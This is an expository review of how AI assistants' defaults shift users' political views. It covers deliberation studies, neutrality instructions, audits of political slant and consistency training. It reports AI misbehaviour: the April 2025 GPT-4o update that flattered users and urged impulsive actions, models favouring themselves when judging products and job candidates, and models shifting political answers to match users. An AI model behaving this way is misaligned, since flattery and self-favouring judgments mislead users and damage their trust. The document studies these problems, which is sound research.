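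*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested newer models and let people talk to them. The study assigned each of 4,088 Americans to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. About three-quarters of the participants discussed a policy topic, such as taxes, voting rules or how chatbots should behave, and the rest talked about travel. In the policy conversations, the system prompt told the model only to keep its name and developer secret, so the models were very close to their default configuration. A suggested opening message, which participants could edit, asked the model to be a discussion partner while they explored their own views.

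People who discussed policy spent ten minutes on it on average, and about 44% said the conversation had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, their ratings of specific proposals moved by an average of 0.94 points on US policy and 1.30 points on chatbot policy, counting movement in either direction. Some of this is noise, because people seldom give exactly the same ratings twice, but their views shifted significantly more than the travel group's. The shifts were modest compared with those Hackenburg and colleagues produced by telling models to persuade.

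To judge whether this influence was acceptable, Hewitt and colleagues needed a standard that didn't depend on anyone's politics. They chose the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together to talk in small groups and question competing experts. Then they survey them again. The researchers used four American polls from 2019 to 2023, covering 65 proposals, and put the same proposals to the people who talked to chatbots.

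The researchers defend this standard by arguing that people can accept a fair process without agreeing on what its outcome should be. A conservative and a liberal may want opinion on a wealth tax to move in opposite directions, but both might accept a change that followed a balanced discussion. Participants in these polls also learn relevant facts, and when they change their minds, it is mostly for reasons they recognise as good. If a chatbot moves opinion in much the same way, the researchers argue, there is an initial case that its influence is acceptable. This standard is better than requiring no effect on beliefs, a test the deliberative polls themselves would fail.

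The average changes after the chatbot conversations did resemble those after the polls. Proposals that gained support among the citizens who deliberated tended to gain support among chatbot users too, both on US policy (p = 0.02) and on chatbot policy (p = 0.01). The travel group's changes showed no such relationship. The similarity held for subgroups defined by party and by initial opinion.

But the two processes affected disagreement differently. In the polls, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points, while after the chatbot conversations it hardly changed. Individual opinions became slightly more spread out after the conversations, but not significantly more than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, though they didn't test it, that sycophancy could explain the difference, since a chatbot that tells people what they want to hear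 doesn't challenge them the way a neighbour who disagrees would.

The similarity in direction is encouraging but limited evidence of good influence. Experts chose the briefing materials for the polls, and the researchers accept that no one can make that choice neutrally. For example, if the briefings and the models' training text both gave more space to the case for solar power, both would move people towards it, whether or not the balance was fair. The polls also go out of date. The researchers left out immigration, among other issues, because the relevant information had changed since the last poll. They warn developers against training models to match the polls, partly because a model might sometimes inform people better than a poll did.

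### GPT-4o's changed personality in April 2025

How readily a model agrees with users is also a default, and in April 2025 OpenAI accidentally made ChatGPT too agreeable for a very large number of people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explains that the company wanted to make ChatGPT's default personality more intuitive and effective. After the update, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April, ChatGPT began to flatter people and tell them they were geniuses. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes more worrying behaviour, such as validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions.

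The fault came from post-training. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, along with changes intended to improve the model's memory and give it fresher data. Each change had looked useful separately, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's checks failed for a similar reason. The company tried the new version on a small number of users, who liked it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an investigation for the *New York Times*, that these users were also more likely to come back every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the model validated people too readily and did too much to keep them talking. But OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy,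 and it released the version because of the users' reactions.

After users complained, OpenAI edited the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the damage. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about a day. The company called that version more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that it was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained about "the last couple of" updates, which included the restored version.

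Nobody ran an experiment on users during the few days the update was live, so it isn't clear how far it changed what they believed. The newspaper found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine were hospitalized and three died. This pattern continued through the spring and summer, so the brief update can't explain it. It's also unclear from individual cases how many of these crises would have happened anyway. But the cases do suggest that persistent agreement can be dangerous for some people, which is a more serious harm than a shift of 0.1 points on a political scale.

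If the episode involved a goal, it was OpenAI's. The company measured how often people returned and released a version that brought them back, but nobody is known to have told the model to flatter anyone. An auditor who read the system prompt for persuasive instructions, as Salvi and colleagues propose, would probably have found nothing wrong, and would have had to examine how the model behaved to find the fault.

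Most of OpenAI's later changes were of that kind. It added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said that problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty could now block a launch, even if users liked the model. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, to let some users try new versions early, and to announce even subtle updates and their known limitations. It hadn't announced the April update in advance because it expected only slight effects.

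In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. It validated users less and challenged delusional thinking. Some users found it cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI then let people choose a personality, such as candid, quirky or friendly. This gives users more control, but many may never change the default. In the retirement study, most employees kept the default contribution of 3% of their pay, although fewer than 1% of employees hired before automatic enrolment had chosen that rate. Commercial pressure also continued. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a target of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

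### Every source has defaults

A newspaper chooses its front page, a teacher chooses examples, and Wikipedia's editors choose an opening sentence. Sunstein (2015), in *The Ethics of Nudging*, argues that even nature and the weather nudge people, so it makes sense to object to particular nudges but not to nudging in general. In a Verfassungsblog post of the same name (2015), drawn from that work, he gives the example of a country that presumes every voter supports the incumbent leader unless the voter indicates otherwise. Voters could opt out, but the default would still be undemocratic.

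This argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks an assistant should have no influence. Critics of AI defaults therefore need to show a specific way in which they are worse than people's defaults.

They usually reply that AI defaults reach more people and vary less. Newspapers disagree with one another, so their slants partly cancel out across a population. If millions of people ask the same model the same question, its slant pushes them all in the same direction. In a hypothetical country where ten million users are evenly divided on a policy, a default that moved 1% of them from one side to the other would give that side a lead of 200,000 people, and few users would notice.

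There is strong evidence that these systems have the necessary reach. OpenAI said that 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time of the April update, and acknowledged that a single default couldn't suit all of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries later put the number at 800 million. But these figures show only how many people a default could influence. No study has yet measured a shift in a whole population's opinion and traced it to an assistant's default.

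The evidence that different models influence users in similar ways is mixed. Hewitt and colleagues found that the six models they tested had very similar effects, with no significant overall differences on any of the 12 topics after correcting for the number of comparisons. If that is right, switching to another company's assistant would do little to escape a shared slant. But only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the experiment could easily have missed moderate differences. Other studies have found clear differences in what models write, including Buyl and colleagues' comparison of American and Chinese models and Convovo's test of which candidates models choose.

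There is also little sign that the models draw people towards a single opinion, since people's ratings did not become more alike after the conversations that Hewitt and colleagues studied. A default of agreeing with people may even push their opinions apart by reinforcing what each person already thought.

Shopping offers somewhat better evidence of uniformity. ProMarket reports that conversational AI shifts shoppers' attention from best sellers to established brands, which are often more expensive, and that in large simulations a few of these brands received most of the top recommendations. A small company competing with them might find that every assistant recommends the same rivals.

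AI defaults are also harder to inspect than some alternatives. Karell contrasts the opaque development of chatbots with Wikipedia, which emphasises transparency about how people edit its entries. Users noticed the April update quickly because the flattery was absurd, but they would be much less likely to notice a change that made history summaries slightly more liberal.

### Responsibility for unintended influence

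Developers could still argue that unintended influence is less objectionable than intended influence. Several critics of nudging similarly distinguish surroundings that happen to affect people from surroundings that someone designed to affect them. They say that one person's choice comes under another person's control only in the second case.

Ivanković and Moles (2025), in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, reply that the distinction matters much less once someone can reliably predict the effects of every option. They imagine a cafeteria manager who inherits a layout his predecessors arrived at by accident, knows what it will lead customers to eat, and leaves it alone. They consider him as responsible for the result as a manager who designed the same layout on purpose. The same doesn't apply to a beginner who can't predict the layout's effects.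 The argument is stronger for something new, which has no existing layout to leave alone. An AI developer's situation is close to this, because post-training has to reward some kinds of answer.

How far this applies to developers depends on what they can predict. They can measure slant in a model's answers, but that doesn't tell them how much the answers will change users' opinions. Experiments on users can, but there are few so far. For political slant, most developers are somewhere between James and the beginner. For sycophancy they have less excuse. In April 2025 OpenAI's testers were uneasy, but the company had no measurements of sycophancy. It has since added tests for it to its release process. If the tests work and OpenAI releases another model that flatters people, it will have done so knowingly.

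## Does an instruction to be neutral produce neutral answers?

The easiest way to try to correct a slanted default is to add a line to the system prompt telling the model to be neutral. If this worked, it would easily resolve much of the worry about defaults.

An instruction to be neutral works only if it makes answers less slanted and keeps them stable across different wordings and different users. An assistant that is balanced about "undocumented migrants" but one-sided about "illegal immigrants" is neutral only for people who use the first term. Stability across users matters because opposite slants can cancel out in an average. If an assistant told every liberal that abortion should always be legal and every conservative that it should never be, its average position across equal numbers of each would be in the middle, but no user would have received a neutral answer.

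### Telling a model to be unbiased

One of the clearest failures of a neutrality instruction comes from outside politics. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) tested whether models favour themselves. They gave a model two names, such as GPT and Gemini, with a list of pleasant and unpleasant words, and told it to write one of the names after each word. A model with no preference would score about 50%. On ChatGPT's website, GPT-4o scored 90% in its own favour against Claude and 98% against Gemini. Google's and Anthropic's models also strongly favoured themselves.

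GPT-4o's preference disappeared when it was tested through the API, where it scored 51% and 53%. Lehr and colleagues suspected that the API version had no information about which model it was, since the website's system prompt appears to begin by identifying the model as ChatGPT. Adding one such line brought the scores back above 90%. When the line named a rival instead, GPT-4o favoured the rival almost every time.

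The researchers then kept the identity line and added an instruction to be neutral and unbiased. Gemini 2.0 Flash's preference didn't change, and GPT-4o's weakened only slightly.

The same thing happened when the models rated things that could affect people: a job candidate who had praised one chatbot and dismissed another, a security product built on one of them, and the safety of a medical chatbot. Their ratings favoured the option linked to their assigned identity 65.6% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. When the researchers repeated six of these twelve tests with the neutrality instruction, the figure was 64.9%.

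System prompts can affect this behaviour, since a line naming the model reversed it. The instruction to "be unbiased" more likely fails because it doesn't tell the model what to do differently. In the hiring test, the model rated one candidate at a time. GPT-4o gave an average of 5.17 out of 7 to the candidate who praised it and 4.98 to the one who praised Gemini, and either rating looks reasonable alone. But this can't be the whole explanation, because in the word task the model saw both names and the imbalance was obvious. These models are also fairly old, and newer ones may follow such an instruction better.

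### Instructions that describe the answer

Neutrality instructions have done better in politics, as in Andrew Hall's experiment with changed prompts and the balanced answers that Stray and colleagues tested.

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic publishes for the Claude app. They used 50 pairs of subjects with roughly opposite places in American politics, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights, or Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. They sent Claude Opus 4.7 matching requests about the two subjects in each pair, for example to argue that each is good. Five phrasings and four judgments (good, bad, right and wrong) gave 1,000 pairs of requests.

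GPT-5.5 graded the answers in two ways. For "sentiment consistency", it compared the two answers in each pair for uneven rhetoric, using a list of 38 techniques. These include hedging only the facts that suit one side, and writing that one side "noted" something while the other "claimed" it. For "helpfulness consistency", it scored how fully each answer did what the user had asked.

| Claude Opus 4.7 | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency | Average |
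|---|---|---|---|
| Without the instructions | 39.3% | 64.3% | 51.8% |
| With the instructions | 50.8% | 52.4% | 51.6% |

The instructions made Claude's rhetoric more even and its answers less helpful by about the same amount, so the average of the two scores barely moved. Phan and colleagues conclude from this that prompting alone doesn't remove the bias. But helpfulness counts for half of that neutrality score. Despite the name "helpfulness consistency", the grader scores each answer in a pair separately, so a model that was equally cautious about Obama and Reagan would lose points even though it treated them alike.

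The instructions reduced slant, though scores reached only about half of the maximum. They also made answers less helpful, a tradeoff that some users would accept and others wouldn't. For example, a student who needs a strong speech against gun control for a debate has little use for one full of caveats. The loss of helpfulness may even explain the reduction in slant, because an answer that hedges everything contains less rhetoric that could favor one side.

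Anthropic's guidance probably had more effect than the instruction to "be neutral and unbiased" because it describes a neutral answer as one that omits personal opinions, uses neutral terms and gives several perspectives. A model can follow these rules without detecting any bias in itself. This explanation is tentative, because nobody has yet tried both kinds of instruction on the same model and the same bias. The difference may also arise because a preference for one's own name is harder to remove than a political slant.

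### The Washington Post's 30-word answers

Several outside audits have measured the slant of models without instructing them to be neutral, so their results show roughly how much slant such an instruction would have to correct.

In June 2026, the *Washington Post* tested six models (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). ChatGPT's model, GPT-5.5, gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always gave both sides. Grok used left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones, as did Arya, a chatbot that the company Gab positions as conservative.

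The newspaper's 30-word limit probably affected these figures, because it is also an instruction and conflicts with any default of covering both sides. GPT-5.5's 80% may therefore mainly reflect which side it puts first when it has few words. That is still a lean, but someone who asked ChatGPT the same question without a limit might well see the other side in the next paragraph.

According to Mediaite, a reporter scored each answer by whether it included a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. This method is simple, but it does not measure how much space each side gets, so an answer with 25 words for one side and five for the other would count as presenting both. Readers may also disagree about which arguments are left-leaning, particularly when an argument is a statement of fact.

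The *Post* also switched personalisation off. AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, a short summary of the test, reports that the *Post* used the models' APIs. The results therefore show how a model answers without information about the user or the consumer app's instructions. This is a sensible way to compare models, but it is less informative about the answers given to a conservative who has used ChatGPT for two years with its memory on. Those answers might have less of a left-leaning slant, or a slant the other way.

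Gemini's result also depends on the task. *AI Election Policy* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026) reports that Google wants its tools to offer a range of perspectives when people ask for political information, which the *Post* rewarded. But on Phan and colleagues' test, where the user asks for one side, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 40.5% for sentiment consistency, barely above GPT-5.5's 38.0%, although the two models were at opposite ends of the *Post*'s ranking. Gemini evidently had a strong tendency to present both sides, which is useful when someone asks an open question but doesn't ensure that it argues equally well for each.

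Political pressure seems to have changed little. GPT-5.5 still leaned left in the *Post*'s test, despite President Trump's order calling for "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes a separate test in which researchers gave seven chatbots political quizzes meant for people. Only Grok had changed significantly as politics in Washington shifted.

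### One developer's model in the app and the API

In Convovo's test of the 2026 midterm races, GPT-6.1 Sol nearly always chose Democrats and Grok 4.7 nearly always chose Republicans. IBTimes UK reports that the two models named the same candidate in fewer than 10% of the races. The consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok declined to choose.

The models also used different sources before choosing. Grok cited a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of its answers, the website of the conservative group Turning Point Action in 23%, and posts on X in 41%. ChatGPT's model often used Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit, and OpenAI has content partnerships with the last three. An instruction to be neutral would have to affect what a model searches for as well as how it writes, because a fair summary of one-sided sources would still be one-sided.

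Grok was more likely to recommend a Democrat when the Republican faced a serious controversy, such as allegations of sexual harassment. So its 92% reflects both party preference and some judgment of the candidates, and the test doesn't separate the two.

The contrast between the API and the apps shows that OpenAI and xAI can use configuration to keep a voting recommendation from almost everyone who uses their apps. But the refusal is an extra rule for the product, and it doesn't necessarily change the preferences that appear without it. A company that builds its own voting guide on the API has to add the rule itself. In CITP Blog's repeat of its test, most of the few matches that ChatGPT named after the election were Democrats, which is another hint that the preference remains despite the rule.

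Refusing to recommend a candidate also doesn't make the rest of the conversation neutral. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. It told him that it shouldn't say how to vote but could compare the candidates on criteria he chose. On immigration, it listed several positions of the sitting senator, Shelley Moore Capito. It had found less about her opponent, Rachel Fetty Anderson, and said it had avoided assigning her generic Democratic positions. This was careful and probably accurate, but Johnson still learned more about Capito than about Fetty Anderson.

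Developers often object that API tests misrepresent their products, and sometimes they are right. GPT-4o showed an enormous preference for itself on the website but none through the API. But the objection doesn't always hold. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) covers an audit for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, in which Claude gave wrong or outdated information in about one in three answers to questions about voting. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because part of the research used the API, but the nonprofit said it had compared Claude's API answers with those on the website and found them similar. Auditors can't know in advance which behaviours will differ, so they need to test the app itself before making claims about it.

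### The same question in different words

People rarely word their questions as carefully as researchers do, so a model that is balanced in a researcher's test may not be balanced in ordinary use. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested how far ordinary political vocabulary changes a model's position. They asked ten models about ten topics from American, British and Australian politics, such as abortion, gun control and the war in Gaza. Seven of the models were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them, and three were closed.

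In one experiment, researchers wrote two versions of each question that differed only in the terms each political side prefers, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". They placed the answers on a five-point scale from one side of the issue to the other. Every model's answers moved towards the side whose vocabulary the question used, by an average of 0.74 points across models and formats. In some pairs, the model's two answers fell on opposite sides of the issue.

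| Pairs in which the model changed sides | Multiple choice | Open text | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open-weight models | 24.0% | 9.8% | 16.9% |
| Three closed models | 7.3% | 1.2% | 4.2% |

The three closed models differed greatly in stability. On multiple-choice questions, the answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna changed sides in 20.9% of pairs. Neither Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite nor Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in more than 0.9% of them. GPT-6 Luna was among the less stable models in the study, so choosing a closed model did not guarantee stability.

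The open-text figures are closer to ordinary use, since people rarely ask a chatbot to choose from five options. They are lower but less certain. Three language models scored the open answers, and the share of pairs in which the open-weight models changed sides ranged from 7.8% to 20.5%, depending on the scorer.

Some of these changes are defensible, but a change of emphasis shouldn't turn support into opposition if the policy question is the same. "Illegal immigrants" refers to the same people as "undocumented migrants" but stresses their breach of the law, so a question that uses it may reasonably get an answer that says more about the law. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge that the terms aren't strictly equivalent.

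In a second experiment, the questions contained an assumption that favoured one side. A question about immigration, for example, might assume that immigrants strain public services or that they help the economy grow. The average gap between the two versions was 1.14 points, larger than for vocabulary. The multiple-choice part of this result is rather weak evidence, because the models rated their agreement with two separate statements. Someone can consistently believe that immigration strains services and helps growth, but a model that agreed with both statements would appear to have changed its position. In open text, where there was no statement to agree with, the effect was larger still for eight of the ten models.

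None of these experiments included an instruction to be neutral, so they can't show how much one would help. They do show why trying only one wording of a question is a poor test of such an instruction. A deployer who adds "be balanced" and tests it with one polite question about immigration still doesn't know how the system will answer users who are angry about immigration.

### The same question from different users

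Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also added a short biography of the user to the same survey questions. The user's race, gender, age and education made little difference to the answers, but stated ideology made a large one. Answers for liberal and conservative users differed by 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and 1.48 for Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite often gave no usable answer, and did so more often for conservative users than for liberal ones.

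People don't usually begin a conversation by describing themselves. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) had a simulated user reveal their politics while talking. He ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems, reaching the three closed ones through their APIs. The user chatted about a topic, revealed a view on it, asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?", and then pressed twice for a direct answer. The view was assigned at random, so any consistent difference in treatment came from what the user had said.

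Timoneda recorded separately whether a system took a position and what the position was. He counted an answer as declining to take a position if it set out both sides without endorsing either. On abortion, he scored positions from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

| System | Declined to take a position | Lowest and highest average across groups of users |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 and 8.40 |
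| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 and 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 and 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 and 4.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Mostly moderate |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | 100% | None |

If neutrality means stating no opinion, Gemma came closest, declining all 900 times. GPT-5.5 nearly always answered, and its answer depended on who was asking. Its answer to strong liberals was that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases, while strong conservatives usually got a compromise. DeepSeek's model seldom answered, but its answers to different users could be almost opposite.

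Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and in only 3% of its answers to everyone else, a pattern most audits would miss. Some of the conservatives got a liberal answer and some a conservative one, so Claude wasn't simply agreeing with them. Users couldn't have noticed the pattern because each saw only one conversation. Whether the positions were liberal or conservative is much less certain than how often Claude took one, because it was judged from only 65 scored answers.

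Timoneda concludes that neutrality is easier to declare than to implement, because OpenAI and Anthropic both promise it but their models treated the two sides unequally. This is a fair judgment of the companies' training but a less fair one of their apps, because the tests didn't include the apps' system prompts. The tests also pressed twice for a direct answer, which is demanding but not unrealistic.

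Answers about climate change and Nazism suggest that stability is possible. Five of the six systems held the same position on both topics whatever the user had said earlier, while Grok gave more ground to climate sceptics. All six adapted to the user on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so they mirror users on some topics but not others. Developers can train models to hold a position once they have decided what it should be. Abortion is harder because developers want the model to take no position, and a user who keeps pushing for one can lead it to break that rule.

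The results can also change between versions. Grok 3 moved towards both liberal and conservative users on abortion, but Grok 4.3 moved only towards conservatives. An audit that reported one average position for each version could easily miss this change.

### When the test supplies the slant

If models are this sensitive to wording, the wording of the tests matters too. Researchers often build test prompts from templates, inserting a topic into a fixed sentence such as "What is your opinion on [X]?" This method is quick and treats every topic the same way. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) compared such prompts with ones that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote to imitate real users.

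Chalkidis first asked people which prompts a real person would be likely to type. They judged the imitations about as realistic as genuine prompts from chat logs, and the templated prompts clearly less realistic. Language models distinguished the templated prompts from the rest even more sharply. This is a concern because a model that can recognise a test may behave differently during one, although Chalkidis didn't show that this happens.

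He then gave both sets to OpenAI's GPT 5.4 mini and xAI's Grok 4.3. Three other models rated the answers from −2 (wholly on one side) to +2 (wholly on the other). When the prompts were meant to be neutral, GPT 5.4 mini's answers were on average 0.48 points from the centre with the templates, a modest but clear slant, and 0.07 with the imitations, which is almost none.

Most of the gap came from climate change and the war in Ukraine, where the inserted phrases contained assumptions that, in effect, made the questions leading. One template asked about "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which seems to have led the model to treat the problem as serious. Another mentioned "the Russian invasion". On requests for information about climate change, answers leaned towards urgent action by an average of 1.63 points with templates and 0.39 with imitations.

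The lower figure may not be the true one, because a prompt written by Claude may have its own peculiarities, and Chalkidis had too few genuine prompts to measure slant with those. Zero is also the wrong target for climate change, where the evidence favours one side. The study tested only two models, so the size of the effect in others is unknown, but a gap of 0.4 points on this scale could easily change an audit's result from favourable to unfavourable.

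Phan and colleagues' test is open to the same objection. It uses five templates, one of which ends with "Don't hold back!", and some of its paired prompts are requests people rarely make, such as arguing that empathy is wrong and then that logic is wrong. The test can still detect uneven treatment, but its scores don't measure the share of ordinary conversations that are fair.

### Training for consistency

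Phan and colleagues propose changing the model so that even-handed treatment no longer depends on an instruction. Their method, political consistency training, is a form of post-training in which a grader model scores the answers.

One part of the training rewards balance. For each topic, Gemini 3.1 Pro writes two anchor answers in advance, one left-leaning and one right-leaning. The grader scores the model's answer from 1 (most left-leaning) to 5 (most right-leaning), and a 3, midway between the anchors, gets the highest reward. The other part uses separate prompts and rewards answers that do what the user asked without refusing or hedging.

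Either reward alone would produce a bad model. If only balance counted, the model could refuse everything, since a refusal favours nobody. If only helpfulness counted, it could write whatever propaganda the user wanted. So on the balance prompts, Phan and colleagues multiply the two scores:

reward = reward for balance × reward for helpfulness

The researchers multiplied the scores, so a perfectly balanced refusal scores zero overall because its helpfulness is zero. Adding the scores would have given it credit for its balance. Under Anthropic's instructions, answers likewise became more even in rhetoric but less helpful.

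Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model, on about 1,000 prompts. They graded the results with a different model, GPT-5.5, so that the scores wouldn't just reflect how well Qwen3-14B had learned to fit the grader used in training. The last column below gives scores on Anthropic's paired prompts, which they hadn't used for training.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency | Even-handedness on Anthropic's prompts |
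|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% | 90% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |

Both kinds of consistency improved together, which the system prompt hadn't achieved for Claude. A small model also overtook much larger ones, though its training used the same list of rhetorical techniques as the test, which gave it an advantage on the first two measures. The 98% on Anthropic's prompts is more convincing, but even those scores depend on the conditions. Anthropic reported 95% for Opus 4.7, compared with 90% here.

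The training also affected behaviour that it hadn't targeted. Before training, when the model was made to choose between American policies, its choices were about as liberal as GPT-5.5's. Training moved them towards the centre. The researchers also inferred how much the model valued the lives of people with different politics by making it choose between outcomes for different groups. Before training, the value it placed on their lives differed from the value it placed on a moderate's by a factor of about 28 on average. Afterwards the factor was about 5, which is a large improvement but still too big a difference to call the model neutral.

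The main weakness is that the model learns to treat the midpoint between two anchor texts written by Gemini as the balanced answer. If Gemini writes a weak conservative case and a strong liberal one, the midpoint will be liberal. This is Raz's baseline problem again, except that a language model now chooses the baseline. Phan and colleagues checked anchors from several models before choosing Gemini's, but they haven't tried anchors that people wrote and labelled.

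A midpoint is also the wrong target when one side has the facts right. The researchers say that their method affects only points on which left-leaning and right-leaning accounts differ, not those on which they agree, and their list of techniques includes false balance as a kind of bias. That should help when both anchors accept the same facts. But if the right-leaning anchor on vaccines repeated a false claim, the reward for balance would train the model to move halfway towards that claim unless the grader detected the error.

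The topics are American or broadly Western, and the researchers trained only one small model. A deployer who uses a closed model through an API generally can't retrain it this way and would have to rely on the developer or a system prompt.

The training also covers only single replies, so it hasn't been shown to help in conversations like Timoneda's, where users revealed their politics over several turns before asking anything. Phan and colleagues suggest adapting the method to sycophancy, with one anchor that flatters the user and one that contradicts them, but they haven't tested this.

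## Do users trust neutral systems, and should they?

Training might make an assistant's answers more even-handed, but people wouldn't necessarily trust it more. OpenAI expects trust to follow from objectivity, but that requires users to notice that an assistant is neutral and prefer it to one that takes their side. Even then, they might trust it on matters where its neutrality doesn't indicate how reliable it is.

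### How Americans rate political answers

In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 10,007 Americans to compare pairs of answers that 24 models gave to 30 political questions, such as whether to abolish the death penalty. Participants didn't see the models' names. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that they made 180,126 evaluations, and that Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views.

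Republicans saw a stronger slant in AI models than Democrats did. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people rated OpenAI's models as the most slanted, xAI's as the second most, and Google's as the least. The slant they saw in OpenAI's models was about four times what they saw in Google's. When the researchers repeated the exercise with models available in late summer 2025, people rated xAI's Grok as the furthest left (Hall, *AI's Political Architecture*). Convovo's test a year later had the opposite result.

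The researchers also told models to take a neutral stance. People saw less slant in the answers, rated them better, and said they trusted them more and would be more likely to use the model. The effect on perceived slant was strongest among Republicans, whose interest in using the models rose modestly. This is the best support for the developers' claim, because the researchers changed the instruction and saw trust rise as a result.

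The neutral answers also used more words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex". One of Alibaba's models argued for abolishing the death penalty without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, whereas a neutral answer from a Google model acknowledged uncertainty and gave strong arguments for both sides. The Google answer was both fairer and more cautious in tone, so it's hard to know whether fairness or tone earned people's trust. If it was mostly tone, a developer could earn the same trust by adding cautious phrases to a one-sided answer.

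In Hall's essay, Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers that people scored as unslanted higher in quality than answers slanted towards their own side. He infers that Americans don't, on the whole, want political flattery. But this comparison sorts existing answers by perceived slant, and the ones seen as unslanted may also have been clearer or more thorough. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, people slightly preferred answers on their own side to balanced ones. Together, the studies suggest that developers would lose little approval by making their systems neutral, and might gain some.

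Neither study had people judge answers to their own questions, and someone who wants support for their view may be less pleased to get both sides.

### When people expect bias

An assistant's reputation can also change how much people believe it, even if its behaviour stays the same. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one view that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control is beneficial or that trade deficits shrink national wealth. Each person discussed one such view over three rounds with ChatGPT, which the researchers had instructed to argue truthfully for the economists' position.

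Before the conversation, some participants saw a blank screen. Others read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the party they opposed. The strongest version of this message also described Sam Altman's possible political ties and included a picture of him with a politician from that party, Nancy Pelosi for Republicans and Donald Trump for Democrats.

Agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a five-point scale among people who saw the blank screen and by 0.86 among those who saw the strongest message, so the message reduced persuasion by 28%. In the blank-screen group, 34.4% gave up their view entirely, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the strongest message. This second group also wrote more and argued more.

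This is good evidence that suspicion of political bias weakens an assistant's influence. It also shows that trust can change without any change in trustworthiness, since ChatGPT had the same instructions in every group. If the economists are right, the warning made people more likely to keep a mistaken belief.

DiGiuseppe and Robison suggest that perceived neutrality may be one reason chatbots are currently so persuasive. The experiment supports this only indirectly. It made people more suspicious, but no group heard that ChatGPT was unusually fair, so the experiment can't show that advertising an assistant's neutrality would make the assistant more persuasive.

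An older experiment did describe a chatbot favourably to some participants. In 2023, researchers at MIT and Arizona State University had 310 people talk for about half an hour to a chatbot that offered mental health support. They told one group that the chatbot had no motives, another that it cared about the user's well-being, and a third that it was manipulative and would try to deceive them. Half of each group used a chatbot built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and the other half used a version of ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s.

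MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* reports that 88% of people told that a chatbot was caring believed it, as did 79% of those told it had no motives, but only 44% of those told it was manipulative. People who expected a caring chatbot also rated its advice higher, although all groups used the same chatbot.

One sentence from a company could therefore lead people to trust a system more than it deserves. But some of the difference in ratings may have been deserved, because people who expected the chatbot to care tended to write more warmly, which made its replies warmer too. The effects were also larger with GPT-3 than with ELIZA, so the technology mattered too. The experiment is too old, and too far from politics, to show how many people would believe a similar claim about ChatGPT today.

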